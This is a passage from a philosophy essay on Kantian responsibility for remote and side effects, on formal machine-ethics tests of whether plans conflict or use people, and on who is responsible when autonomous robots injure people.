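On this account Cora does not wrong Dave. The means–circumstances distinction therefore blocks the argument if other principles support the distinction and the argument is about who has a complaint. But MacAskill and Mogensen do not limit the argument to complaints. Someone may believe that she has a strong moral reason not to cause deaths, even if nobody could complain about them, and this would be enough to keep her at home. Unruh's reply would serve such a person better.

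Kant's own rules of imputation give worse results. Suppose Cora drives to the shop slightly above the speed limit. Speeding is wrongful, and if the bad results of a wrongful action are imputable however remote, she is the author of every death that follows from her trip over the coming centuries. The lives it saves do not count in her favour. Her neighbour, who takes the same road to give a friend a free lift to hospital, gets credit for all the lives his trip saves and no blame for the deaths. This is as absurd as paralysis and a strong reason to accept Hartman's limit. Under that limit, Cora would answer for hitting a pedestrian if her speeding caused the collision, but not for Dave.

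If Cora keeps to the speed limit, her trip is merely permissible and Kant's rules do not cover it. On Reath's reading, she acts on her own authority, which suggests that she is responsible for the results. But Reath also limits responsibility to results that match the moral character of the action, and the deaths cannot meet this condition because a trip to buy milk has no moral character.

### Better predictions

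Unruh's reply applies to Cora only because nobody can predict the remote effects of her drive. If she knew from a reliable forecast that leaving at nine would probably lead to someone's death, and that leaving at ten would not, she would be raising the risk of a death by leaving at nine. Better predictions can therefore make people responsible for remote effects that would otherwise be nobody's responsibility.

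In *Foresight, Accident, and Imputability*, Mozzachiodi reads Kant as holding that responsibility depends on what people could reasonably have foreseen, given their situation and the abilities they have developed. This reading is hard to reconcile with Kant's treatment of the liar. It fits better with Kant's remarks on negligence and prudence, which Mozzachiodi draws on, and with Hartman's amended version of the rules.

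Mozzachiodi uses factory accidents as a historical example. Classical liberals often blamed accidents on the individual who failed to foresee and prevent them. In the twentieth century, health and safety law moved much of the responsibility from workers to employers, because employers were better able to anticipate, reduce and insure against accidents. Mozzachiodi argues that data-driven forecasting makes this inequality much greater, since private companies increasingly control the best predictions. Those who have these predictions can avoid being at fault, while everyone else remains liable for outcomes they could not reasonably have anticipated.

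Better forecasts can leave a company with fewer accidents to answer for, but they can also make it more clearly at fault when it ignores them. Suppose a haulage firm's software predicts that a certain junction will be unusually dangerous on Friday, and the firm sends its lorries another way. A self-employed driver without the software goes through the junction and hits a cyclist. Only the driver has an accident to answer for. But if the firm had ignored the forecast and one of its lorries had hit the cyclist, it would have been more clearly at fault than the driver. A firm could also try to avoid fault by not asking for the forecast, so a sensible standard has to consider what it could easily have found out.

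Mozzachiodi suggests duties to disclose predictions, giving more people the capacity to make them, and public oversight of forecasting systems. The case for disclosure seems strongest when a prediction concerns danger to people's bodies or property, as at the junction. But if the firm owes the cyclist a warning, that duty must rest on more than the firm's knowledge, because Kant did not hold people responsible for the results of failing to do more than they owe. A law requiring firms to share such warnings would create the duty.

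Whether the agent can predict an effect matters less when the effect is only on someone's circumstances. A supermarket chain may be able to predict the week in which its new branch will put the village grocer out of business, but this gives the grocer no better claim than the Gloucester schoolmasters had.

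## Formal tests of whether plans conflict

A forecast helps people avoid wronging others only if they can tell which of the predicted effects would be wrongs. Researchers in machine ethics, who try to write moral principles into computer programs, would like a test that programmers can apply without relying on intuition. John Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University proposed testing whether people's plans conflict. They set out the test in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018) and restated it with the business ethicist Thomas Donaldson in *Taking Principles Seriously* (2021).

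### The autonomy principle

An *action plan*, in this work, is an action together with the reasons the agent takes to justify it, such as "if I want milk and the shop is open, I will go and buy some". Each reason must be necessary for the agent's decision, and together they must be sufficient. The agent must also state the plan as generally as her reasoning allows. In Hooker and Kim's example, an ambulance driver turns on his siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss. If he would also do this when late to collect his children, his real plan is to use the siren whenever he is in a hurry.

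An ethical plan must satisfy three principles. The generalization principle requires that the agent's reasons could still hold if everyone with those reasons acted as she does. A man who steals a watch from an open display because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone did the same, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it. The utility principle requires the agent to choose an action that she can rationally believe will do at least as much good overall as any alternative that satisfies the other two principles. The autonomy principle forbids her to adopt a plan if she cannot rationally deny that it is inconsistent with someone else's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent.

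Hooker and Kim base the autonomy principle on the universality of reason, the idea that reasons that justify an action for one person justify it for anyone to whom they apply. Suppose a man locks his business partner in a cupboard so that she will miss a vote. She could conceivably have the same reasons for locking him in, so he must accept that she would then be justified. Kim and colleagues conclude that he contradicts himself, because he is "deciding not to do what I decide to do".

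This conclusion does not quite follow. Two tennis players can each accept that the other has equally good reasons to try to win, and neither thereby decides to lose. If the argument shows that the man with the cupboard contradicts himself, it seems to show that the tennis players do too. We could reply that the partner loses control of her own body while the losing player does not, but that reply relies on an idea about what belongs to whom as well as on the universality of reason.

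The 2021 paper expresses the test in a formula. From the point of view of an agent *a*, her plan is consistent with another person's if

◇ₐP(A ∧ A′) ∨ ¬□ₐP(C ∧ C′)

Here C stands for *a*'s reasons and A for her action, while C′ and A′ are the other person's reasons and action. P means "it is physically possible that", ◇ₐ means "*a* can rationally believe that", and □ₐ means "*a* cannot rationally deny that". So the plans do not conflict if *a* can rationally believe that the two actions could both occur. They also do not conflict if she can rationally believe that the two sets of reasons could not both hold, because the plans would then never require incompatible actions.

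### The bus stop and the brake

Kim and colleagues illustrate the formula with a woman who wants to catch a bus. She plans to cross the street if the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. She steps out without noticing a car, and a passer-by pulls her back. He plans to stop her if she is about to cross and a car is coming. Their actions are incompatible, because she cannot cross while he is holding her back. But her plan applies only if no car is coming and his only if one is, so their reasons cannot both hold, and he does not violate her autonomy. In Hooker and Kim's version, he would have violated it if he had pulled her off a clear road.

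This is a neat account of rescue. Rescue is awkward for Ripstein's theory because the passer-by takes hold of the woman's body without her permission. But the account depends on how we state her reasons. If she plans to cross when she *sees* no cars, her reasons and the passer-by's can both hold at once, and the rescue becomes a violation. Kim and colleagues could answer that her reason for crossing is that the road is clear, and that looking is only her way of checking. That seems right, but somebody has to interpret her plan before applying the formula.

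People often ask how logical rules like these can allow for exceptions. Hooker replies, in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), that the principles apply to an action only together with a rationale that specifies when to perform it. He therefore sees no need for a nonmonotonic logic, in which new information can overturn a conclusion. The woman's plan needs no exception for cars because it already mentions them. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the test's result depend heavily on which conditions a plan contains.

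In the other main example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a fast car while another car follows closely behind. If the driver in front brakes hard, the car behind may run into her. Kim and colleagues first test braking against the plans of the driver behind. Braking is consistent with those plans because the driver in front can rationally believe that the driver behind might avoid a collision, even if this is improbable. They then test not braking against the pedestrian's plans. The driver in front cannot rationally believe that the pedestrian could carry out his plans if she hit him, and her reasons and his can apply at the same time. Not braking would therefore violate his autonomy, so she must brake. An earlier version of the paper, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), explains that this is not a trolley dilemma, because braking need not cause an accident, while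 not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian.

### Consent, crowds and unethical plans

In this test, consent adds a condition to a person's plan. Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, imagine a patient who plans to travel next month and signs a release before a robot operates on her. By signing, she changes her plan to "if there are no complications from surgery, travel next month". If complications keep her at home, the robot has not interfered with that plan.

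Hooker and Kim also discuss a robot that offers medicine to a patient in a nursing home. She refuses the medicine and does not want the staff to know. They hold that the robot may tell the staff, because her wish for secrecy is not an action plan. But if the staff respond by confining her to the building when she had planned to go out, they hold that the robot's report violates her autonomy unless she agreed to such reports when she moved in. She must also have understood the policy and had realistic alternatives to agreeing.

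The formula does not include these requirements, so it cannot distinguish consent from resignation. Suppose a woman plans to take the short way home if no gang is waiting there. A gang is waiting, but she does not notice it. The gang's plan is to turn people back whenever it is waiting there. Her reasons and the gang's cannot hold together, just as the pedestrian's and the passer-by's could not. Under the formula, their plans therefore do not conflict when the gang blocks her way, even though she has not agreed to anything.

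Hooker and Kim also need to deal with cases in which an agent is bound to harm somebody but not any particular person. Someone who throws a bomb into a crowd may be unable to say whose plans it will ruin. They therefore propose a principle of *joint autonomy*, which compares the agent's plan with the plans of a whole group. In the 2018 version, the agent violates the group's autonomy if

□P(C ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) ∧ □(A ↪ ¬(A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ))

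The numbered letters stand for the reasons and actions of the people in the group, and the hooked arrow means that one thing interferes with another. The bomber cannot rationally deny that everyone's reasons could all hold at once, or that the bomb will stop them from all doing what they plan. Kim and colleagues also require the group's plans to be consistent with one another, because otherwise the bomber would not be the reason they could not all succeed.

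Hooker and Kim argue that stopping an unethical plan does not violate autonomy, because such a plan lacks coherent reasons and so is not strictly an action plan. A robot may grab its owner's arm to stop him from stealing a phone, but it must not lock him in a closet to stop him from cheating on his taxes, because this would also prevent him from doing many ethical things.

This exemption is broader than it looks, because Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical if it violates the utility principle. Suppose a man is driving to the cinema when he could do more good by visiting his lonely uncle. His plan is unethical by this standard, so a neighbour who let down the man's tyres would not violate his autonomy, as long as this prevented nothing else. The neighbour might violate some other principle, but the man himself would have no complaint. Kant avoided this result by treating the duty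 to help others as a duty of virtue.

### The last carton again

We can apply Kim and colleagues' formula to the last carton of milk, a case they do not discuss. Suppose the shopper and his neighbour each plan to buy the carton if they want milk and the shop has some. They cannot both buy it, and their reasons can both hold at once, since two people can want milk when only one carton is left. Their plans therefore conflict under the formula. If the shopper knows about his neighbour's plan, buying the milk seems to be wrong under the principle.

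The principle would condemn the neighbour for buying the milk just as it would condemn the shopper. It protects only ethical plans, but a plan is unethical if it conflicts with an ethical one, so at most one of their plans can be ethical, and the principle does not determine which. The utility principle could break the tie in favour of whoever needs the milk more, but Kantians do not usually think that the shopper wrongs his neighbour whenever she needs it more.

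The philosopher Fritz McDonald makes a similar objection in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative* (2022). Two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, and one reaches the table first and takes it. Their plans conflict, but he has done nothing wrong. McDonald takes the part of the formula about reasons to be a test of whether the agents' reasons differ, but it is a test of whether those reasons can both hold at once. The objection still applies when this is corrected, because both guests can want the cheese.

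A natural reply is that sensible people make conditional plans. Suppose the shopper and the neighbour each plan to buy the carton if they reach it first. Under the formula, these plans do not conflict, because they cannot both be first. The conditional version describes their plans quite well, since neither intends to pull the carton out of the other's hands.

But a slight change of wording brings the conflict back. Suppose each plans to buy the carton if it is still on the shelf when they arrive, and the neighbour arrives five minutes after the shopper. The carton could still be there at both times if the shopper left it alone. His purchase, rather than his reason for it, prevents her condition from being met, and the formula compares reasons only with other reasons, so the plans still conflict.

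We could amend the formula so that plans are also consistent when one person's action makes the other's condition false. The shopper would then pass, but so would the person who takes the milk from the neighbour's fridge. The neighbour planned to make pancakes if there was milk in the fridge, and taking the milk makes that condition false. Murder would also pass when the victim's plan was to visit his sister on Sunday if he was still alive.

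Keeping the formula and relying on the condition about being first creates a similar problem. If the neighbour's flatmates often steal from her, she may plan to use her milk only if she gets to it before they do. A flatmate's plan to take it if he gets there first is then consistent with hers. We want to say that she should not have to get there first. That is true because the milk is hers, so we have to know what belongs to whom before we can say which conditions her plan should contain. Valentini found the same circularity in Ripstein's account of freedom.

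The principle also does not cover people who are wronged without having their plans upset. If the neighbour has forgotten about the milk, taking it conflicts with no plan of hers. The stranger who napped in a woman's bed while she was at work did not conflict with any obvious plan either. She would have wanted him to stay out, but Hooker and Kim do not count a wish as a plan. They could still condemn the nap under the generalization principle, since people would change their locks if everyone with a copied key did this. That might show that his reasons were incoherent, but not why the woman has a complaint that nobody else has.

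### Merely possible escapes

Under the formula, the plans in the braking example don't conflict as long as the driver behind *might* avoid a collision, even if he is so close that he has only one chance in a thousand. The plans of a driver who texts at the wheel don't conflict with those of the pedestrians ahead either, because they might all reach the other side. The formula also could not distinguish the club whose ball hit Bessie Stone from one that sent balls into the road every afternoon.

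If we took physical possibility this seriously, even not braking might pass, since the pedestrian could conceivably throw himself clear at the last moment. Kim and colleagues treat his injury as certain while relying on an improbable escape for the driver behind, and their verdict depends on this difference. The 2018 formula is stricter because the test is whether the agent can rationally deny that she will interfere with someone, rather than whether she can believe an escape is possible. An action that is nearly certain to injure someone might therefore fail. But the formula doesn't define "interferes", the word we wanted the test to explain.

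Joint autonomy makes the treatment of risk even odder. When a car drives itself, Kim and colleagues treat the designer of its software as the driver. A designer who writes the braking rule for a million cars can reasonably expect each driver behind them, taken separately, to escape injury, but cannot reasonably expect all of them to. Under the 2018 formula, the rule would therefore violate those drivers' joint autonomy, while a single person who braked in the same situation might violate nobody's autonomy. A rule against braking would violate the joint autonomy of the pedestrians, so the designer would have no permissible rule.

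Kim and colleagues can answer that the utility principle deals with risk. They use it to explain why a driver should wait for a gap before joining a busy road in places where other drivers do not expect anyone to push in. But this answer has the same problem as Learned Hand's formula for negligence. A driver can decide what to do by weighing the danger against the time saved, but that does not settle whether the people she endangers have a complaint.

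In the braking example, a failure to act also counts as an action that can conflict with someone's plans. This is plausible for a driver who is already bearing down on a pedestrian. But a walker who ignores a drowning stranger also does something inconsistent with the stranger's plans. The formula does not distinguish the two cases, so every refusal of an easy rescue becomes a violation of autonomy, not just a breach of a duty of virtue.

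### Causal models of using a person

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) try to formalize the Formula of Humanity. They represent a situation as a *Kantian causal agency model*, which lists the available actions, the background conditions, the possible consequences and the people involved. Equations describe how these cause one another. For example, a light comes on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken. The model also records the goals of each action, and whether each action or consequence affects anyone for better or worse.

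One thing causes another in these models if both occur and the other would not have occurred without it. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects her positively and none affects her negatively. Lindner and Bentzen offer two readings of what it is to treat her as a means:

- On the narrow reading, something that the action brings about, or the action itself, affects her and also helps cause one of the agent's goals.
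- On the wide reading, the action or any of its consequences affects her, whether or not this helps the agent.

An action is permissible if it treats no one as a means without also treating them as an end. The model covers only effects the agent knows about.

When an action harms a person only as a side effect, the choice of reading determines whether the action is permissible. The workman on the side track in Bystander does not help to save the five, who would survive even if he did too. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Bentzen and Lindner (2017) explain that on the narrow reading the bystander does not treat him as a means and may pull the switch, but on the wide reading she may not, because she treats him as a means without treating him as an end. They let whoever builds the model choose the reading.

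The narrow verdict also depends on where the harm is placed in the model. Lindner and Bentzen attach it to the workman's death, which does not help to save anyone. If we attached it to the pulling of the switch, something that affects him would help to save the five, and the bystander would be treating him as a means. Lindner and Bentzen do attach the harm to the act in their version of Kant's false promise, where borrowing affects the lender negatively. So the model reproduces the closeness problem that double effect faces.

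The milk cases raise the same difficulty. If we record only that the neighbour ends up without milk, then on the narrow reading neither the shopper nor the taker treats her as a means, because her lack of milk does not help them. On the wide reading, both do if they know about her. We could separate the cases by recording that taking milk from her fridge affects her in itself while buying it from the shop does not, but then we would be supplying the answer ourselves instead of deriving it from the model.

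Lindner and Bentzen's idea of treating someone as an end also differs from what most Kantians mean. In their example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased. Alice's happiness is a means to Bob's goal but not one of his goals, so giving her the flowers is impermissible under their principle, even though everyone benefits. They accept that the principle is demanding, and say that anyone who takes a taxi must have the driver's earnings among his goals. Yet it is hard to see what Alice could complain about. But the dentist who secretly fluoridates his patient's teeth can pass the test if healthy teeth are his goal, because the model does not represent the patient's consent.

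The simple account of causation has another problem, which Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge. If someone shoots a man who is about to die of poison, the shot does not count as a cause of death, because he would have died anyway. Likewise, if a competitor would have sold the dictator the same weapons, the arms trader's sale does not cause the civilians' deaths in the model, so it does not treat the civilians as means even on the wide reading.

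### The cost of checking a plan

Lindner and Bentzen's test is part of a software library called HERA, which takes a model of a situation and reports whether an action is permissible. Their test judges one action at a time. Judging a plan of many actions can take far more computing. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel prove this in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* for several other principles, including a rule that an agent may cause harm as a side effect but not as a means to a goal.

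To apply this rule, a program must check whether the agent would still have reached the goal without the harm. If several actions in the plan produce the same effect, removing it from only one of them may make no difference. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, a lamp and a candle both light a room, and an object stays visible unless both go out. The program may therefore have to check every combination of such actions. Twenty actions have about a million combinations, and forty have about a trillion.

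| Principle | Cost of checking a plan |
|---|---|
| No action in the plan is bad in itself | Polynomial time |
| The plan causes no avoidable harm | co-NP-complete |
| The plan uses no harm as a means | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | co-NP-complete |
| No other plan would have a better result | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial time means that the work grows at a manageable rate as plans get longer. For a co-NP-complete problem, anyone can quickly confirm that a plan is impermissible once shown the right combination, but computer scientists generally believe that no method finds that combination quickly in every case. They believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder still, so comparing a plan's result with those of all its alternatives is probably harder than finding out whether the plan uses harm as a means. These results concern the worst cases, and a plan with three or four steps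 is easy to check under any of the principles. The results also depend on someone having already specified which effects are bad.

### McDonald's objection

McDonald argues that formal principles of this kind cannot replace moral insight. Part of the argument is a doubt that an AI system could judge what it is rational to believe, or could imagine a world in which everyone acts on the same plan. This was a fair doubt about the neural networks of 2022, but language models now routinely answer such hypothetical questions.

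The other part does not depend on how capable machines are. McDonald thinks Kim and colleagues should have given more weight to the Formula of Humanity, but that applying it requires two judgments that facts alone do not settle. The first is who counts as a person, which philosophers have explained in terms of self-government, desires about one's own desires, or the ability to respond to reasons. The second is whether someone is using a person merely as a means. A program that learned to recognize human beings perfectly could still be unable to make either judgment.

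McDonald uses two examples to argue that a plan can satisfy all three of Kim and colleagues' principles and still be wrong. In *Lock*, the buyers of a self-driving car agree that it will keep them locked in unless they are going to do whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. In *Veer*, everyone agrees that a car facing an unavoidable crash may swerve into pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people in the car. McDonald holds that both agreements treat people merely as means.

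*Lock* is a good example because the car makes its passengers serve other people's purposes. Kim and colleagues could object that nobody can coherently consent to this, but they would need to say more about what coherent consent requires. *Veer* is less convincing. If the car swerves onto the pavement because that is the only way to avoid the crash, the pedestrians do not help to save anyone, since the passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty. On Kleingeld's account of use, this looks like Bystander, not Footbridge. The pedestrians may well have a complaint, but it is not obviously that someone used them.

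*Veer* therefore shows how hard it is to recognize mere use, though not quite in the way McDonald intended. It also suggests that a formal model can help. Under Lindner and Bentzen's narrow reading, we have to ask whether the pedestrians contribute to saving the passengers, and a careful answer corrects the first impression. But somebody must still decide who belongs in the model and what counts as affecting them, and McDonald's objection seems right about these decisions.

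### The Universal Law Logic

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, also objects that Lindner and Bentzen rely on an informal and subjective notion of affecting someone. Olson's alternative, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, formalizes a different principle of Kant's, the Formula of Universal Law, which requires people to act only on maxims that they can at the same time will as universal laws. In this logic, a maxim joins an action to a purpose, as in "I will make a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money to travel".

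To apply the test, we suppose that the agent acts on her maxim in a world where everyone with the same purpose does the same kind of thing. If her action would no longer achieve its purpose there, she is committed to believing both that it works and that it does not, so the maxim is impermissible. For the false promise, the proof uses three facts: someone else also wants money to travel, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people stop believing such promises if anyone breaks them. In that world nobody would believe the promise, so it would bring in no money.

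Singh had already automated a version of this test in *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), using Isabelle, a program that searches for proofs and counterexamples. Olson adds explicit laws of cause and effect and rules about what a rational agent wills. The logic can also distinguish two kinds of duty. A plan to get a job securely by murdering a rival candidate fails because someone else would murder the murderer for the same job, and this yields a strict duty. A plan never to help others, in order to have more leisure, fails because nobody could stay alive without help, but this yields only a duty to help some people some of the time.

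Olson leaves conditions out of maxims because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. This stops an ambulance driver from passing the test by saying that he uses his siren only on the way to see his boss. But it also removes the condition that let the shopper pass Hooker and Kim's test, that he buys the carton only if he gets there first. Suppose his maxim is to buy the last carton in the only open shop in order to have milk. If everyone who wanted milk did this, his purchase would no longer be a reliable way to get it, and the proof against the murderer would also apply to him. If his maxim is to buy a carton of milk, this problem does not arise. Olson accepts that the logic assumes well-described maxims, and notes that a murder might pass if the maxim described it as destroying a collection of cells.

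The logic also cannot represent an effect as unintended. Under one of its rules, whoever wills something wills everything that follows from it. If pulling the switch causes the workman's death, a bystander who wills to pull it also wills his death. This does not make pulling the switch impermissible, because the test depends only on whether her action would still save the five if everyone did the same, and the workman's death does not affect that.

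A side effect that harms someone else therefore affects the verdict only if, once everyone acted as the agent does, the harm would defeat her own purpose or prevent her survival. The mine owner whose waste poisons his neighbour's well would still save money if every mine owner dumped waste the same way. We could add that nobody would survive if all the water were poisoned, but this would produce only the weaker kind of duty. So the logic, like Kleingeld's account, has trouble explaining the neighbour's complaint.

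## Whether a machine's action can wrong someone

Even a program that tested plans perfectly would run on machines that sometimes injure people. Suppose a delivery robot swerves round a puddle on the pavement and knocks over a woman coming out of her gate, breaking her wrist. A courier who did this because he was looking at his phone would have wronged her, since he owed it to her to watch where he was going. The robot has hurt her just as badly, but it is not clear that it owed her anything.

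Kant calls something a person if we can impute actions to it, and a thing if we cannot (6:223). Elke Elisabeth Schmidt (2022), in *Kant on Trolleys and Autonomous Driving*, explains that only a free being under the moral law can perform what Kant calls a deed, and so count as the author of its results. Engineers call machines autonomous in a much weaker sense. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, describes such machines as learning for themselves how to act in a wide range of situations, after their makers give them objectives, rewards and constraints. The robot may have learned on its own that puddles slow it down, but it is still a thing by Kant's definition.

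A legislature could make the robot a legal person, as it does with companies. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes legal personhood as a formal device that lets an entity bear rights and duties. It distinguishes legal agency, which concerns the external conditions in which entities interact, from moral agency, which concerns their internal motivations. The woman could then sue the robot if it had a bank account. But the money would have to come from the people who made or ran it, and we would still want to know whether one of them had wronged her.

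### Harm without a duty-bearer

We usually think that someone violates a right only by breaching a duty. If a machine has no duties, and acts so independently that we cannot trace the harm to any human's breach, it seems that nobody has violated the victim's rights. The philosopher Linda Eggert calls this problem "agency without duties".

Eggert finds it inadequate to accept this and treat the injury as bad luck, like being struck by lightning. In her view, being hit by a self-driving car differs both from being hit by a reckless driver and from being hit by a trolley that the wind set in motion. She also thinks that harm to people who have a right against it should have serious consequences, such as duties to compensate them.

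Judith Jarvis Thomson once held that rights can be violated without any moral agent, which would give the woman a complaint against the robot itself. Jeff McMahan objected that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to moral constraints, and so cannot violate rights. If we accept Thomson's view so that people injured by robots have a complaint, it is hard to see why people injured by boulders should not have the same one.

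Alternatively, designers could make machines act as if they had duties. Eggert compares a machine following a moral rulebook to the man in John Searle's thought experiment, who knows no Chinese but answers questions in it by following a rulebook. She thinks the machine would lack a moral agent's ability to recognize certain reasons as moral and work out how they apply in unfamiliar situations, and would not care about getting the answer right. She is probably right that the machine would not be a moral agent. But the woman at the gate only needed the robot to stop, and would not have minded if it did so without caring about her.

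### Rightful machines

Wright builds on this thought in *Rightful Machines*, arguing that designers should try to make machines fulfil duties of right before duties of virtue. Duties of right concern only outward conduct, so a robot that moves with the care required of a human courier has done all that pedestrians can demand, even though it has no motives.

This also avoids a dilemma about building ethical machines. If a machine cannot freely choose its principles, it can only imitate ethical action. If it can choose them freely, we would violate its freedom by installing a system that forces it to be ethical. Wright suggests that a system enforcing only duties of right might not violate the rights of even a truly autonomous machine, because such duties are enforceable. This is doubtful, since the police may stop a thief but may not fit everyone with an implant that makes stealing impossible.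 However, the problem arises only if the machine has a right to freedom.

Wright adds that duties of right are easier to specify than duties of virtue. It is hard to say how much the general duty to help others requires, but a legislature can say what people must do at the scene of an accident. But the Minnesota statute Wright uses as an example requires "reasonable assistance", and designers would still have to work out what is reasonable, so the advantage is only one of degree.

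Wright contrasts this approach with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which millions of people said online what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Most preferred to save more people rather than fewer. They also tended to favour the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the overweight and high-status people over low-status people. Wright thinks cars programmed with these preferences would be immoral machines, because they would not treat people as equals.

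Wright holds that only public law can settle disputed rights, so the size of the majority makes no difference. Once a legitimate public authority settles a dispute, its decision takes priority over anyone's private ethical judgment. Wright calls this the priority of right. Kant says that people who reject public authority and rely on their own judgment do wrong "in the highest degree" (6:308n).

### The driver and the footbridge

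Wright uses the priority of right to explain why most people would turn the trolley if they were driving it but would not push the heavy man off the footbridge. Foot had explained this by saying that duties not to injure people outweigh duties to help them. Wright thinks a duty's priority depends instead on whether it belongs to right or to virtue.

In the footbridge case, the duty to save the five is a duty of virtue. The heavy man's right to life is a matter of public law, which has already settled that nobody may force him to die to help others. Someone who thinks pushing him would be better must therefore defer to the law. An earlier version of the paper, *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas*, adds that even if the heavy man had an ethical duty to jump, nobody could enforce it.

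The driver has a legal duty not to kill the one workman, but he also has a legal duty to the five to drive safely. Wright supports this with the case of a motorist who sees five people stranded in her lane. If the next lane is empty and she stays where she is, she breaches her duty to drive safely. Both of the driver's duties are duties of right, and the priority of right does not settle conflicts between them, so Wright thinks it is rational for him to fall back on violating as few rights as possible.

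Wright does not regard this as a complete answer, because justice normally forbids violating one person's rights to spare several others. Suppose that the law really does require the driver both to turn and not to turn. Writing OB for "it is obligatory that" and *a* for turning the trolley, we have

OB(a) ∧ OB(¬a)

Wright argues that the state cannot rightfully enforce either obligation, because nobody could consent to a system that would punish him whatever he did. A legislature or court must therefore specify the duties so that they no longer conflict. There may be no decisive reason to prefer one solution, and jurisdictions may choose differently, as American states do on whether careless victims can recover damages.

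This affects the kind of logic that a machine needs. In standard deontic logic, the usual logic of obligation, ¬(OB(a) ∧ OB(¬a)) is a theorem, so a program using it could not represent a driver who is obliged both to stop and not to stop. But lawmakers do create such conflicts by accident. A town might require drivers to stop at stop signs, forbid them to stop in front of military bases, and then put up a stop sign in front of a base. Wright wants a logic that can represent the conflict but requires it to be resolved. Nonmonotonic logics can do this by requiring a choice between consistent sets of obligations. Wright leans towards logics of belief revision, which make every change to the rules explicit. Hooker saw no need for nonmonotonic logic because a well-stated plan already contains its exceptions, but in this example the people who put up the stop sign did not foresee that the rules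 needed an exception.

A car whose brakes have failed must act even if the legislature has not yet decided what it should do. Wright has suggested that, in the meantime, a machine should look for a principle of justice that favours one consistent reading of the law, and use an ethical principle such as minimizing harm only if there is none. The workman on the side track could object that this is the kind of private judgment that the priority of right was meant to exclude. Wright can fairly answer that there is no public decision to defer to yet, but this means that the priority of right gives the least help in the cases that people most wanted it to settle.

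### A robot on the footbridge

Suppose someone puts a robot on the footbridge and programs it to push heavy people in front of runaway trolleys. Eggert worries that delegating the act could seem to make it permissible. Pushing someone may be wrong partly because the agent treats that person as a tool. A robot has no such attitude. If the attitude is what makes pushing wrong, the robot does nothing wrong by pushing someone, and it is hard to explain why nobody may put it there.

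Autonomous weapons raise the same difficulty. If one destroys a munitions factory and kills civilians nearby, we may be unable to tell whether it was aiming at the factory or the civilians, or whether a machine can aim at anything in the relevant sense. Eggert suggests relying on the rights of potential victims instead, for example by programming weapons never to kill civilians.

This worry is most serious for accounts like Kleingeld's, which hold that whether an agent uses someone depends on the agent's reasoning. But the programmer reasons even if the robot does not. Her plan for saving people on the track depends on heavy bodies just as it would if she pushed them herself. She does not know whose body it will be, but someone who sets a mantrap in a wood does not know whom he will catch either. On Wright's view, too, the maker would be liable for battery and perhaps murder, despite having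 delegated the act.

It is harder to say who wronged the heavy man if nobody planned the push. Perhaps the makers rewarded the robot for saving lives, and it learned this method by itself. In that case, the makers did not use him, since he had no place in their reasoning. He may still have a complaint against them for carelessly releasing a robot that might do this.

### Designer, deployer and user

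The woman with the broken wrist may likewise have a complaint about carelessness, but we need to know against whom. Eggert notes that people can be reckless if they know that a system may cause harm, or negligent if they don't know but should. Suppose the designer's tests showed that the robot swerves without checking for people in gateways. If the designer sold it without disclosing this, he exposed pedestrians to a risk that he could not allow everyone to impose. If he instead told the delivery firm to use it only on wide pavements, and the firm sent it down a narrow street, the firm wronged her. The customer who ordered soup could not have foreseen any of this. But if he had chosen a faster setting after watching the robot knock over a dustbin, he might have wronged her too.

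*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the view that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility". This should not be taken to mean that a fixed amount of responsibility is divided among the people involved. The designer and the firm can each owe the woman reasonable care, and neither owes her less because the other owes it too.

Robert Sparrow argues that the actions of autonomous systems may originate in the systems themselves, and Eggert thinks that people who try to trace every harm to human fault may underestimate this. But a firm can know that it is releasing a machine whose behaviour it cannot fully predict. Someone who lets an unfamiliar dog off the lead in a playground cannot excuse himself by saying that he had no idea what it would do. The less a firm can predict what its machine will do, the more reason it has to test the machine before release, keep it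 slow or give somebody a way to stop it.

A robot can injure someone even when everyone has taken enough care. If its use imposed no more risk than people could all impose on one another, nobody has wronged the victim. Eggert points out that the victim may still have a claim to compensation, because such claims can rest on having caused the harm or having benefited from the activity. Eggert also considers whether users might accept responsibility in advance, much as people sign waivers, which could give victims someone to claim from. But the victim signed nothing, so the user's signature cannot release the designer from what he owes the victim.

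Eggert also asks how much it matters that victims have someone to hold to account. Suppose robots would injure ten people a year with nobody at fault, while couriers would carelessly injure thirty, who could all sue. Eggert thinks it would be fetishistic to prefer the couriers because their victims could sue. Some of the ten would have been safe with couriers, but that alone does not give them a complaint if using robots lowered everyone's risk in advance.

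### Steering round people

Schmidt asks what a Kantian should program a self-driving car to do if it can avoid five people only by hitting one. She compares the programmer to Thomson's bystander, because neither started the vehicle, but argues that the answer would be the same for a driver. The duty not to kill is narrow, which means it leaves no latitude. The duty to save lives is wide, so it does not require any particular rescue, and certainly not one that involves killing. The programmer therefore must not make the car turn. Schmidt adds that no duties conflict here, as Kant thought they never could. She presents this as the Kantian position without claiming that it is correct.

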